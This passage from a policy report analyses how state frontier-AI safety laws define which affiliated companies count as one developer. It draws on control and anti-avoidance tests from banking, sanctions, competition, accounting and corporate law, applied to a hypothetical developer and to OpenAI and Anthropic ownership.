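OpenAI has instead tried to change the law. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress agreed, OpenAI would have a single set of rules without moving anything. But Congress may not agree, given that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

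The record shows that developers will put up with a disclosure law that costs little to comply with. It is poor evidence of how they would respond to an expensive law, because California removed the most burdensome parts of SB 53, including compulsory audits, before passing it. Opposition can therefore weaken a bill even if no developer leaves, although the committee analysis does not attribute the changes to exit threats in particular.

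A legislator facing an exit threat should ask which of the law's triggers the move would change. The threat is most believable if the duty depends on where the company trains its models and complying would cost more than moving. A threat to leave the United States is harder to believe, because the federal government could block the move.

### The case that investment moves anyway

The industry's strongest argument is that legal costs could affect where developers expand, even if no company leaves. A cost far too small to justify moving the whole company could still change where a developer puts its next hundred researchers or its next data centre. Developers make such decisions regularly and would have no reason to announce why they chose one place over another. Similarly, Hanna's study of the Clean Air Act found that multinationals regulated under the Act expanded abroad without leaving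 the United States.

Small costs can also add up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules differ in which companies and models they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. Developers must track these differences while constantly changing their models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that human experts may never be able to do this work fast enough, however much companies spend.

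If twenty states each added $5 million a year to Larkfield's costs, the total would be $100 million a year, or 5% of its revenue. Over three years, that would be twice the cost of the spin-off. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the same annual cost would be almost 20% of revenue.

In practice, complying with a second, similar law adds relatively little cost. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York brought its act into line with California's, so a developer can reuse most of its safety framework in both states. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* considers companies unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Some differences remain, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but a developer that can meet that deadline can also meet California's. The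 argument about accumulating costs is therefore much weaker if twenty states copy one law than if they each pass a different one.

The cost also has to vary by location to affect where a company operates. Larkfield would save nothing under New York's law by hiring in Texas instead of San Francisco, as long as it kept its New York customers. Among the state laws, the argument therefore applies mainly to California's.

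A count of companies that left would not capture other effects. A growing developer might keep its revenue below $500 million, or American cloud companies might offer more Chinese models if training their own became too burdensome. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to separate its effects on hiring and construction from those of taxes, electricity prices and the industry's rapid growth. Researchers could eventually compare where large developers expand with where developers below the revenue threshold expand, since the smaller companies have far fewer duties.

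## Control tests: which companies count as one developer

Larkfield's spin-off works only if the research company and the company that sells its models have no common controller. The state laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but they do not define control. A court or New York's regulator will therefore have to borrow a control test from another field or write a new one.

Federal securities rules are a likely source for the definition of control because they use almost the same phrase as the AI laws. They define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". An investor with 27% of Larkfield could not tell from that definition whether it controls the company. Banking, sanctions, competition, labour and accounting rules are more detailed.

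### Fixed lines and judgments about influence

A control test can use a fixed threshold, such as half the shares, or let a regulator judge how much influence one company has over another. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and investors can tell before they invest whether they would cross it. But they can also tell exactly how much to sell to get below it, and share ownership can be a poor measure of control. For example, a founder with 10% of the shares may choose the whole board while an investor with 60% has no vote.

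A regulator who judges influence can consider board seats, loans and supply contracts. This takes longer and requires evidence held by the companies. Different officials may also decide similar cases differently, and an investor may drop a harmless deal because it can't find out in advance how the regulator would decide.

### Votes, directors and influence in banking

American banking law combines the two approaches. A company that controls a bank comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision and has to limit its other business. According to Mayer Brown's *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Final Rule Significantly Revising Control Rules* (2020), one company controls another if it meets any of these conditions:

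- It owns, controls or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting shares, directly or through someone else.
- It controls the election of a majority of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve decides, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it has a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

The tests for votes and directors have fixed thresholds, but Covington (2020) notes that the influence test created "substantial uncertainty". For years the Federal Reserve applied it through what a law-firm memo on Mondaq calls a "patchwork of guidance, precedents and unpublished practices".

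In 2020 the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) set out more of its approach as presumptions, which a company can rebut. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have before the presumption applies. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control* (2020) counts nine kinds of tie, and exceeding the limit for any one of them is enough. Three of them show how the scale works:

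| Investor's share of a voting class | Directors it may have on the board | Business it may do with the company | Senior managers they may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Fewer than half | No limit | No limit |
| 5% to just under 10% | Fewer than a quarter | Under 10% of the company's revenue or expenses | One, but not the chief executive |
| 10% to just under 15% | Fewer than a quarter | Under 5% | One, but not the chief executive |
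| 15% to just under 25% | Fewer than a quarter | Under 2% | None |

An investor that holds a third or more of the company's total equity, including nonvoting shares, is also presumed to control it. When no presumption applies, the Federal Reserve can find a controlling influence based on the facts of the case, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* notes.

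Goodwin (2020) reports that formal proceedings are rare because investors treat the presumptions of control as bright lines and arrange their deals to stay below them. The presumptions therefore share some of the weakness of a fixed threshold, but an investor has to reduce its votes, board seats and business ties together to avoid them.

The limits on business ties are the most useful part for AI, since a developer may depend more on the company that supplies its computing power than on its largest shareholder. The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule does not presume control when investors with 10% or more of the votes threaten to sell their shares unless the company does what they want, although the Federal Reserve had previously raised concerns about such threats (regreport.info, 2020). This omission matters for AI because a cloud company that threatened to withhold chips could put a developer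 under much more pressure.

### Half the ownership in sanctions and export controls

The US Treasury uses a simpler rule for sanctions. When it freezes the assets of people or companies on its main sanctions list, the freeze also covers any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers both, although the person's economic share of B is only a quarter. If the person owns 49% of A and no other listed party owns a share, the rule covers neither company, even if that person chooses A's entire board.

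Export controls on listed foreign companies traditionally did not cover the companies they owned, so a listed company could try to buy restricted goods through a subsidiary. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes this loophole. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued an "Affiliates Rule" to close it. According to Thompson Hine (2025), the bureau modelled the rule on the Treasury's.

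The rule took effect on September 29, but the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on November 10, after trade negotiations with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

Even a simple ownership test depends on information about owners. Fenwick notes that the Affiliates Rule was difficult for businesses without ready access to that information. An AI regulator could get it more easily, because there are few frontier developers and New York will make large ones disclose their main owners. The bigger problem is that a 50% ownership threshold misses most of the ways people control AI companies.

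### Conduct in competition and labour law

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that may include several companies. A parent belongs to the same undertaking as its subsidiary if it exercises decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves in the market. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the European Commission may presume such influence if the parent owns all the shares. The parent then has to prove that the subsidiary acted independently. If the parent owns less, the Commission generally has to show that the parent actually used its influence.

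This test can cover a financial investor. In 2014 the Commission fined the cable maker Prysmian for taking part in a cartel, and held Goldman Sachs jointly liable for €37.3 million because one of its funds had owned the company. Goldman argued that it had been only an investor, but the Court of Justice rejected its appeal in January 2021. Goldman was liable even for a period after Prysmian had listed its shares and the fund had sold much of its stake. For that period, the Commission relied on evidence of control such as the fund's representatives on the board.

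American labour law has an "integrated enterprise" test, which treats several companies as one employer. It has four factors:

- how far the companies' operations depend on each other
- whether they have the same management
- whether one of them controls labour relations for both
- whether they have the same owners or financial control

No single factor decides whether companies count as one. In *Radio and Television Broadcast Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the test to a revenue threshold. The federal labour board took only cases involving radio stations with receipts above $100,000 a year. An Alabama station earned less, but the court let the board add the receipts of other stations in the same group.

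In employment cases, courts often give the most weight to who controls labour relations, because that is what the law regulates. A safety law could adapt the test by giving the most weight to who decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A court would then ask whether the managers of Larkfield's research company make those decisions themselves. The drawback is that the company would not know the answer until a court or regulator had examined how it worked.

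### Control through contracts

Under accounting rules, one company can control another without owning any of its shares. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had kept debts out of its accounts through partnerships that counted as independent if outsiders supplied 3% of their capital. American standard-setters responded in 2003 with a test for companies where share ownership is a poor guide to control, such as those whose shareholders lack real power.

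Microsoft (2026) states the present test in its annual report. An investor must include such a company in its own consolidated accounts if it has both of these:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the company

A loan, guarantee or licence can meet these conditions. A customer that pays for a laboratory's training, chooses its projects and bears the loss when a model fails may have to consolidate the laboratory, even without owning any of it.

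Auditors already check these judgments, so a safety regulator could use consolidated accounts as evidence instead of investigating from scratch. But the test is meant to inform investors, and the activity that matters most to profit may not be the one that matters most to safety. A joint laboratory can also have no controlling company under the test. If two companies must agree on every important decision there, neither has power alone, so each might not have to consolidate it.

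### Larkfield's investor and its research company

Suppose Larkfield's 27% investor has ordinary voting shares, one of seven board seats and no other dealings with the company. It controls Larkfield under the banking test, because it has more than 25% of a class of voting shares, but not under the other two tests.

| Companies | 50% ownership | Banking test | Accounting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor and Larkfield today | Separate | Joined | Separate |
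| The research company and the seller, if the investor keeps 27% of both | Separate | Joined through the investor | Separate, if the licence is an ordinary one |
| The research company and the seller, if the investor sells its research shares and the licence is an ordinary one | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| The same, but the seller pays for training, approves each training run and bears the losses | Separate | Joined if the regulator finds a controlling influence | Probably joined |

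The investor could undo the banking result by selling only 3% of each company, which would leave it with 24% of the votes. Its one director in seven is below the limit of a quarter, and it does no business with either company, so the regulator would have to prove controlling influence on the facts. If the investor also rented computing power to the research company, however, a 24% stake would not be low enough, because business worth 2% of the research company's expenses would trigger the presumption.

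If the seller kept 5% of the votes in the research company, the licence would trigger a presumption of control because the seller provides all of the company's revenue, but at 4% the size of the licence would not matter. This threshold makes sense in banking, where the law mainly concerns investors, but it leaves a serious gap for AI, because a sole customer can greatly influence a laboratory without owning any shares.

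The accounting test comes closest to closing that gap, but the seller could avoid it by letting the research company choose its own training runs. That would be a real change, because the research company's managers could then refuse a project they considered unsafe.

### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows how a holding can fall towards a fixed ownership threshold without anyone selling shares. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft held about 32.5% before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds, and about 27% afterwards. By June 30, 2026, the stake had fallen to about 25%, according to Microsoft's annual report. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further round in November. Issuing new shares on that scale would reduce a stake of exactly 25% to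 about 24.8%.

A test based only on owning 25% of the shares could therefore have given a different answer from one month to the next. The banking presumptions would be less sensitive if Microsoft's shares counted as voting shares, because the two companies do so much business. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In the following quarter it received $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). These payments must be far more than 2% of OpenAI's expenses.

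But Microsoft's shares may not count as voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and banking rules generally treat shares that carry no vote for directors as nonvoting. Microsoft's stake would then count only as a share of total equity, and 25% is below the one-third threshold. Microsoft treats OpenAI as a related party but does not consolidate it, because it concluded that it does not control any company to which the contract-based test applies.

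The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI in October 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its holding at the end of that year, which included $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation clearly controls OpenAI under the banking test because it chooses the board, but no one controls OpenAI under a 50% ownership test.

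Amazon and Google have much smaller stakes in Anthropic and no votes. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to figures from Anthropic's final prospectus reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The underwriters also bought 147 million extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). If the prospectus figures left those shares out, each stake would be lower by less than 0.2 percentage points. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into more shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. Full conversion would give it 23.6%.

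| Holder | Latest stake found in filings or reports | 50% ownership | Banking test | Accounting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, October 2025 | Separate | Joined | Probably joined, as it has both power and a large financial interest |
| Microsoft | About 25% of OpenAI, June 2026 | Separate | Probably separate, unless its shares count as voting shares | Separate, by Microsoft's own assessment |
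| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, November 2026 | Separate | Depends on how the regulator treats nonvoting shares | Probably separate |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, November 2026 | Separate | Depends on how the regulator treats nonvoting shares | Probably separate |

The uncertainty about Amazon and Google arises because their nonvoting shares in Anthropic generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Banking rules count some convertible shares as if they already had votes, with exceptions for certain kinds of sale. If a regulator counted Amazon's and Google's shares this way, each company would have more than 10% of a voting class, and doing business with Anthropic worth 5% of Anthropic's revenue or expenses would be enough for the regulator to presume control.

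Their business with Anthropic is probably well above that level. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google until July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon until April 2036, an average of about $17 billion and $11 billion a year. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google also has some influence over funding, because it can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

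Under the banking test, Anthropic would also have two controllers, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the founders' company holds all of a separate class of voting shares. These special shares probably wouldn't make either one a controller under the accounting test, because they carry voting power but no right to profits.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has already judged some of these relationships. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. In November 2024 it had decided that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. These companies' dealings have changed since then, but the decisions show that a regulator can distinguish degrees of influence between control and independence.

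None of these answers changes OpenAI's or Anthropic's duties today, since each earns far more than $500 million by itself. They would matter if either company spun off its research. OpenAI and the spun-off company would remain affiliates as long as the Foundation chose both boards.

### The cost of counting too many companies

A wide test can make a small laboratory count as a large one. Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue has trained a frontier model, and a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue buys 26% of its voting shares. Under the banking test, the laboratory would immediately become a large frontier developer. If the fuller duties cost it $5 million a year, the figure assumed for Larkfield, that would be a quarter of its revenue.

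The laboratory might turn down the money, or the investor might buy a smaller stake. There is some evidence of the second response in banking, where many investors structure their investments to avoid control and the supervision that follows, according to an analysis on Mondaq. This evidence cannot show how many investors stayed away altogether. Investors in banks also have a stronger reason to avoid control than investors in AI developers, because banking law places the controlling investor itself under supervision and the state AI laws do not.

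Technology companies already keep their stakes in AI developers too small to give them control. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract capped Google's stake in Anthropic. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks large technology companies avoid controlling stakes because these would "raise red flags". The state laws are unlikely to be the reason, because complying with them costs little and many of these investments began early.

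Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic without getting a vote. A test based on votes would therefore let investors fund a laboratory on that scale without becoming its affiliates. A test that counted all equity or all business ties would deter more funding, because almost every frontier developer depends on a large cloud company.

The example of the small laboratory also applies to few companies, because a laboratory that can pay to train a frontier model is hardly small, whatever its revenue. But legislators could reduce the burden further by leaving out the revenue of any investor that neither uses the laboratory's models nor supplies its computing power. This exception would cover a pension fund but not the company that sells Larkfield's models.

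### How banks removed their guarantees

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Large banks are also a small group, so their response to American rules on swaps is a good test of this argument.

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurer AIG sold swaps through a unit with a large London operation and guaranteed the unit's debts. Losses on the swaps helped bring down the whole group, and the American government had to rescue it. In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) power over swaps, including foreign activity with a direct and significant connection to the United States.

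The CFTC's July 2013 guidance applied many of its rules to a foreign affiliate if an American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. An affiliate without a guarantee could trade with other foreign companies largely outside those rules. American banks therefore removed the guarantees from many of their foreign affiliates' contracts. The affiliates still belonged to the same groups and could do the same business from London.

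Reuters reported in August 2015 that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had used such changes, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades had seemed to vanish from American data. By December 2014, some American swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years. Removing guarantees did not cause all of the decline, because foreign dealers were also avoiding American counterparties to stay off new American trading platforms.

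In May 2016 the CFTC extended its collateral rules to certain foreign dealers whose results appeared in an American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee from the parent. It reasoned that a parent might rescue such a subsidiary even if it had not promised to. In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using the same test to decide which foreign companies had to register as swap dealers, but it never adopted that proposal.

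Its final rule came in July 2020, seven years after the original guidance, and was narrower. It covered "significant risk subsidiaries" of American groups with more than $50 billion in assets, but exempted subsidiaries of bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The new category therefore left out many of the banking affiliates that had prompted the change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that people would notice if a developer restructured to escape its obligations. The financial press was reporting on the missing guarantees by 2014, and a developer that moved hundreds of researchers into a new company would be easier to spot than a bank that deleted a clause from its contracts. But noticing the change did not help the CFTC much, because the banks had complied with its guidance. The banks could also give a respectable reason for removing the guarantees, which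 was that an American parent without one has no legal duty to cover its affiliate's losses.

A regulator that can judge influence from all the facts could act on an obvious split, but one that must find a guarantee, or 50% of the shares, could not. The first regulator would still need to see the contracts, because outsiders would notice Larkfield's spin-off but not who had agreed to pay for the next training run.

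New York's regulator could combine the banking presumptions with the CFTC's use of consolidated accounts. It could presume that one company controls a frontier developer if any of these is true:

- It has 25% of the votes or chooses most of the directors.
- It includes the developer in its consolidated accounts.
- It provides more than half of the developer's revenue or training budget, through any mixture of fees, loans, guarantees and free computing power.

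The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it makes its own decisions about training and safety. Larkfield's research company would fall under the presumption whether its licence fee was $400 million or $600 million, because all its revenue comes from the seller. Anthropic's marketplace sales would not trigger the revenue test, because sales through all three cloud companies combined make up less than half of its revenue. The regulator should keep the power to change these figures by rule, because developers will arrange their contracts around them.

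## Look-through and successor rules

A control test groups Larkfield's research company with the company that sells its models only while ownership or a contract still links them. Courts also have rules for disregarding a corporate structure after the fact. Most of these rules developed to help unpaid creditors, so they work better for making someone pay for a disaster than for making a company publish a safety framework.

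### Piercing the veil

Veil piercing makes an owner pay its company's debts. The tests vary by state, but a claimant generally must prove that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and that the owner used this control to commit a fraud or similar injustice against the claimant. Being unable to collect a debt is not enough, since companies exist partly to limit what their owners can lose.

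FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor* reports that American courts pierced the veil in about 32% of cases in one count, covering 1990 to early 2008, and in about 49% of 2,908 cases in another, covering cases up to 2006. The second figure comes from Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010), which also found that claims involving fraud succeeded most often and that individual shareholders were at more risk than corporate groups. Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) examined only claims against parent companies and found that about a fifth succeeded.

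British courts are also reluctant to pierce the corporate veil. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) examined 213 cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that attempts to do so had a low success rate, which had recently fallen. Courts again pierced the veil less often when the owner was a company than when the owner was an individual.

These percentages cover only disputes that reached a decision. They leave out claims that settled or that lawyers thought too weak to bring, so they don't give the chance that a court would pierce a particular structure. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, tried to account for this selection and concluded that a defendant could do very little to protect itself, "apart from being very big". A frontier developer is very big, and it also has lawyers to keep its subsidiaries' accounts and board minutes in order, which makes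 domination harder to prove.

Courts seem to follow a pattern when they pierce the corporate veil. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil*, reviewed more than 300 decisions in which the claimant won. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owner had deceived creditors or drained the company's assets. Larkfield could avoid both grounds by telling customers which company they were dealing with and leaving the subsidiary's money alone.

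Holding a company liable for its sister company's debts usually takes two steps, according to *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law*, a memo by the law firm Epps Coulson. The claimant first pierces the veil between the debtor and the companies' common owner, then extends the claim from the owner to the sister company. California courts have sometimes been more flexible, but coordination between the companies is not enough. The two-step route would probably fail after Larkfield's spin-off, because thousands of small shareholders would have replaced the common owner.

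### Undoing a transfer

Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors pursue the transferred assets instead of the owner. It cost Kerr-McGee's new owner $5.15 billion over Tronox. In most states creditors can win on either of two grounds, and they normally have to prove either one on the balance of probabilities.

Actual fraud requires proof that the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor. Debtors seldom admit this, so courts infer it from warning signs: the debtor moved the assets to an insider, kept control of them, hid the transfer or expected a lawsuit. Constructive fraud does not depend on intent. The creditor must show that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was either insolvent or left with too little capital for its business.

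A creditor challenging a spin-off can already show half of the second case, because the shares go to the shareholders and the company gets nothing in return. The remaining question is whether the company could still pay its debts. If Larkfield moved its customers into a new company in July 2027 and left the research company with $200 million, that might look like enough until a model caused $10 billion in harm. Future victims can sometimes rely on these rules too, but the usual four-year limit would expire in July 2031.

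### When obligations follow the business

A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its liabilities. American courts recognise four traditional exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication.
- The deal was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller.
- The parties made the deal to escape the seller's liabilities.

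The claimant has to prove that one of them applies. The second and third usually require that the owners stay the same and that the seller closes down or becomes a shell. They fit a company that moves everything into a new company and dissolves the old one, but not Larkfield's split as well, because both companies would stay in business.

Some states go further for dangerous products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder whose maker had since sold its business and dissolved. The buyer was still making the same ladders under the same name, and California's Supreme Court held it liable. New York's highest court refused to adopt that rule in 2006, so a person injured by an old model could have a claim against its new owner in California but not in New York.

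Successor rules can pass on a duty to act as well as liability for compensation. In the US labour case *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a new company had bought much of a closed textile plant's equipment and hired many of its workers. The Supreme Court held that it had to bargain with their union because the business was substantially the same and most of its workers had come from the old company. The union did not have to show that anyone had set up the new company to avoid bargaining. A safety law could use the same reasoning to bind a company that acquires a developer's model weights and hires its researchers.

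New York briefly had a successor rule for AI. As first signed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) made anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model its "large developer", provided the seller kept none of those rights. This applied even to buyers that had never trained a model. The 2026 amendments removed the rule.

The rule's obvious weakness was that a seller that kept even one right in the model would also have kept the duties, even if it had become a shell without the staff to perform them. The rule also would not have covered Larkfield's licence, since the research company would have kept its rights. But it would have settled who is responsible for a model after an outright sale, which the current act leaves in doubt.

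### Joint liability and SB 1047

Legislators can make related companies or owners pay without proof of fraud. Under federal pension law, companies in the same group, generally those linked by 80% ownership, share liability for certain pension shortfalls. New York makes the ten largest shareholders of a private corporation liable for unpaid wages. A 2023 bill in the New York State Legislature, *S7539*, proposed similar liability for the ten largest owners of a limited liability company. The claimant has to prove the ownership and the debt, which is much easier than proving domination.

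California came close to adopting a joint liability rule for AI. If two conditions were met, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so that a claimant could collect the whole sum from any of them.

First, the affiliates had to have taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when they developed their structure. Almost every subsidiary limits someone's liability on purpose, so the attorney general would also have had to show that the steps were unreasonable, for example that the affiliates gave a company that trained dangerous models hardly any assets or insurance. The bill did not define "unreasonably" or "affiliated entities", and because the governor vetoed it, no court had to interpret those terms.

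Second, those steps must have produced a structure that would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages. Suppose a Larkfield subsidiary with $20 million in assets had used $300 million of computing power to train a model. A repeat violation could have brought a penalty of $90 million, so the structure would have put $70 million out of reach. With $100 million in assets, the subsidiary could have paid the penalty and this condition would not have been met, though it might have been for a larger award of damages.

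The clause would have been easier to satisfy than ordinary veil piercing because the state would not have had to prove domination or fraud. It also covered sister companies directly. A neighbouring provision would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products, so Larkfield's research company could not have passed its liability to the seller through the licence.

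But the clause took effect only after a developer had violated the act, and it did not change who counted as a developer. A court could have used it to make an injunction effective against a whole group, but only to enforce a duty that some company in the group already owed, so it would not have helped if a restructuring had left no company owing that duty. The clause also applied to "affiliated entities" without saying when the affiliation had to exist, so a company spun off before the lawsuit could have argued that it was no longer affiliated.

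Neither current act has an equivalent. In SB 53, as enacted by the California Legislature, and in the final RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, affiliates matter only for the revenue test. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft that would have let courts pierce corporate structures used deliberately to evade responsibility, but the version signed that December omitted that provision. Both acts preserve remedies under other laws, so ordinary veil piercing is still available.

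The first version of the RAISE Act also let the attorney general seek an injunction. The final act's enforcement section provides only for money penalties, although other New York laws may allow an injunction. This omission matters as much as the missing look-through clause, because a group that can afford the fine may not comply without a court order.

### States that narrow look-through

Some states are making it harder for courts to ignore corporate structure. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) overruled a 1991 decision that had let courts treat related companies as one because of features common in ordinary corporate groups. The act lists nine circumstances that no longer justify this by themselves, including common control, shared directors, shared offices and one company financing another. The last is that a company gets all its business from another company, which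 describes Larkfield's research company.

The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 146*, a bill introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would go further. The claimant would have to prove all of these:

- The owner or affiliate controlled the company so fully that it had no separate mind, will or existence.
- It used the company to commit an actual fraud on the claimant, mainly for its own direct financial benefit.
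- The control and the fraud directly injured the claimant.

The bill covers civil penalties as well as damages, so to make a parent company pay its subsidiary's fine, a state would have to show that the parent had defrauded the state. Leaving the subsidiary without enough money to pay would not be enough.

The choice of state could therefore affect victims' compensation. American courts often decide whether to pierce a company's veil under the law of the place where it was chartered, though some apply their own law. If Larkfield formed its research subsidiary in Louisiana, the most obvious evidence for a victim in California, such as shared directors and a single customer, might prove little.

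It should matter much less for statutory safety duties. Louisiana's act does not affect laws that permit or require a group of companies to be consolidated, so even there a legislature could write a look-through rule for AI. Ohio's bill goes further and would override other Ohio statutes that make an owner or affiliate liable for the same damages or penalties. But it defines those as liabilities under Ohio law, so it should not block a penalty under a New York act that makes the parent itself responsible. A drafter can reduce the remaining doubt by placing the duty directly on each company instead of relying on a court to pierce the corporate veil.

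### General anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule goes further than any of these remedies, because it can restore an obligation that a company has formally avoided by restructuring. Such rules have been used longest in tax law.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted shares her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and received the shares. Every step fitted the statute's definition of a reorganisation, but the US Supreme Court held that she owed the tax because the new company never had a business purpose. The court based its decision on whether the transaction was the kind of thing the statute meant by a reorganisation, not on her wish to pay less tax.

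Congress wrote a version of this approach into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose, both apart from federal income tax effects. Larkfield's spin-off would probably pass a safety version of this test because it would give the two companies different shareholders. The version that moves both halves into new companies and leaves an empty corporation holding the training record would be less likely to pass.

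An anti-avoidance rule can also reinforce a control test. Canada restricts a company's use of past tax losses after someone acquires control of it, which generally means a majority of the votes. In *Deans Knight*, a company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions made an agreement that gave an investor much of the power of a controlling shareholder without a majority of the votes. In 2023, Canada's Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the general anti-avoidance rule applied because the investor had obtained the functional equivalent of control. The dissenting judge objected that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes.

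The government lost in *Alta Energy* (2021), where the same court considered a restructuring by American investors. They had moved a Canadian oil business under a Luxembourg company, which later sold its shares in the business at a gain of more than C$380 million and claimed an exemption under a tax treaty. Most of the judges allowed the exemption because they thought the countries that signed the treaty had accepted the use of such companies.

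These rules exist outside tax law too. An employer that withdraws from a pension plan shared with other employers may owe a large sum. If a principal purpose of a transaction was to evade or avoid that liability, federal law determines the amount "without regard to such transaction". A safety law could copy this wording with little change.

### The case against rules based on purpose

Opponents of a purpose test have three main objections. A company cannot know in advance what a court will think its purpose was, and the two Canadian cases show how hard that is to predict. After a disaster, a judge may see an attempt to evade the rules in a structure that looked sensible when the company chose it. And motive is difficult to prove when a company also had ordinary business reasons for a move, so the outcome could depend on careless emails or the quality of its lawyers.

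Tax law deals with the difficulty of proving motive in two ways. Courts can infer a company's purpose from its actions rather than its directors' thoughts, and legislators can put the burden of proof on the party that has the documents. In Canada, the taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and the avoidance purpose, while the government has to show that the transaction abused the law. Canada also lowered the threshold in 2024, so that avoidance need only be one of a transaction's main purposes rather than its primary purpose.

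Britain addresses the risk of hindsight by setting a high standard. Its tax authority must first ask an independent panel for an opinion, and must then show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A court judges the arrangement by what was reasonable when the taxpayer entered into it.

Tax law has been less successful at removing uncertainty, but that uncertainty should matter less in a safety law. If Larkfield guessed wrong about a disclosure duty, it would have to write a framework it had hoped to avoid. Legislators could also let penalties run only from the date of the regulator's decision, so that an honest mistake would not be expensive. Uncertainty about damages is more serious, because lenders and investors would have to price the risk that one company would pay billions for harm caused by another's model.

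### Rules that fix the structure in advance

Regulators can avoid arguments about why a company reorganised in two ways, both of which American banking law has used. They can decide beforehand which structures they will accept, or they can make a company's status carry over when it reorganises.

Before 2010, the Federal Reserve exempted American holding companies from its capital requirements if they were owned by well-capitalised foreign banks. The Dodd-Frank Act ended this exemption after a transition period. The requirements applied only to holding companies that owned a bank, so Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 moved their American banks out from under their main US holding companies. Deutsche Bank's holding company, Taunus, had about $350 billion in assets. It kept its large securities business but was no longer a bank holding company, so it did not have to raise the extra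 capital the Act would have required.

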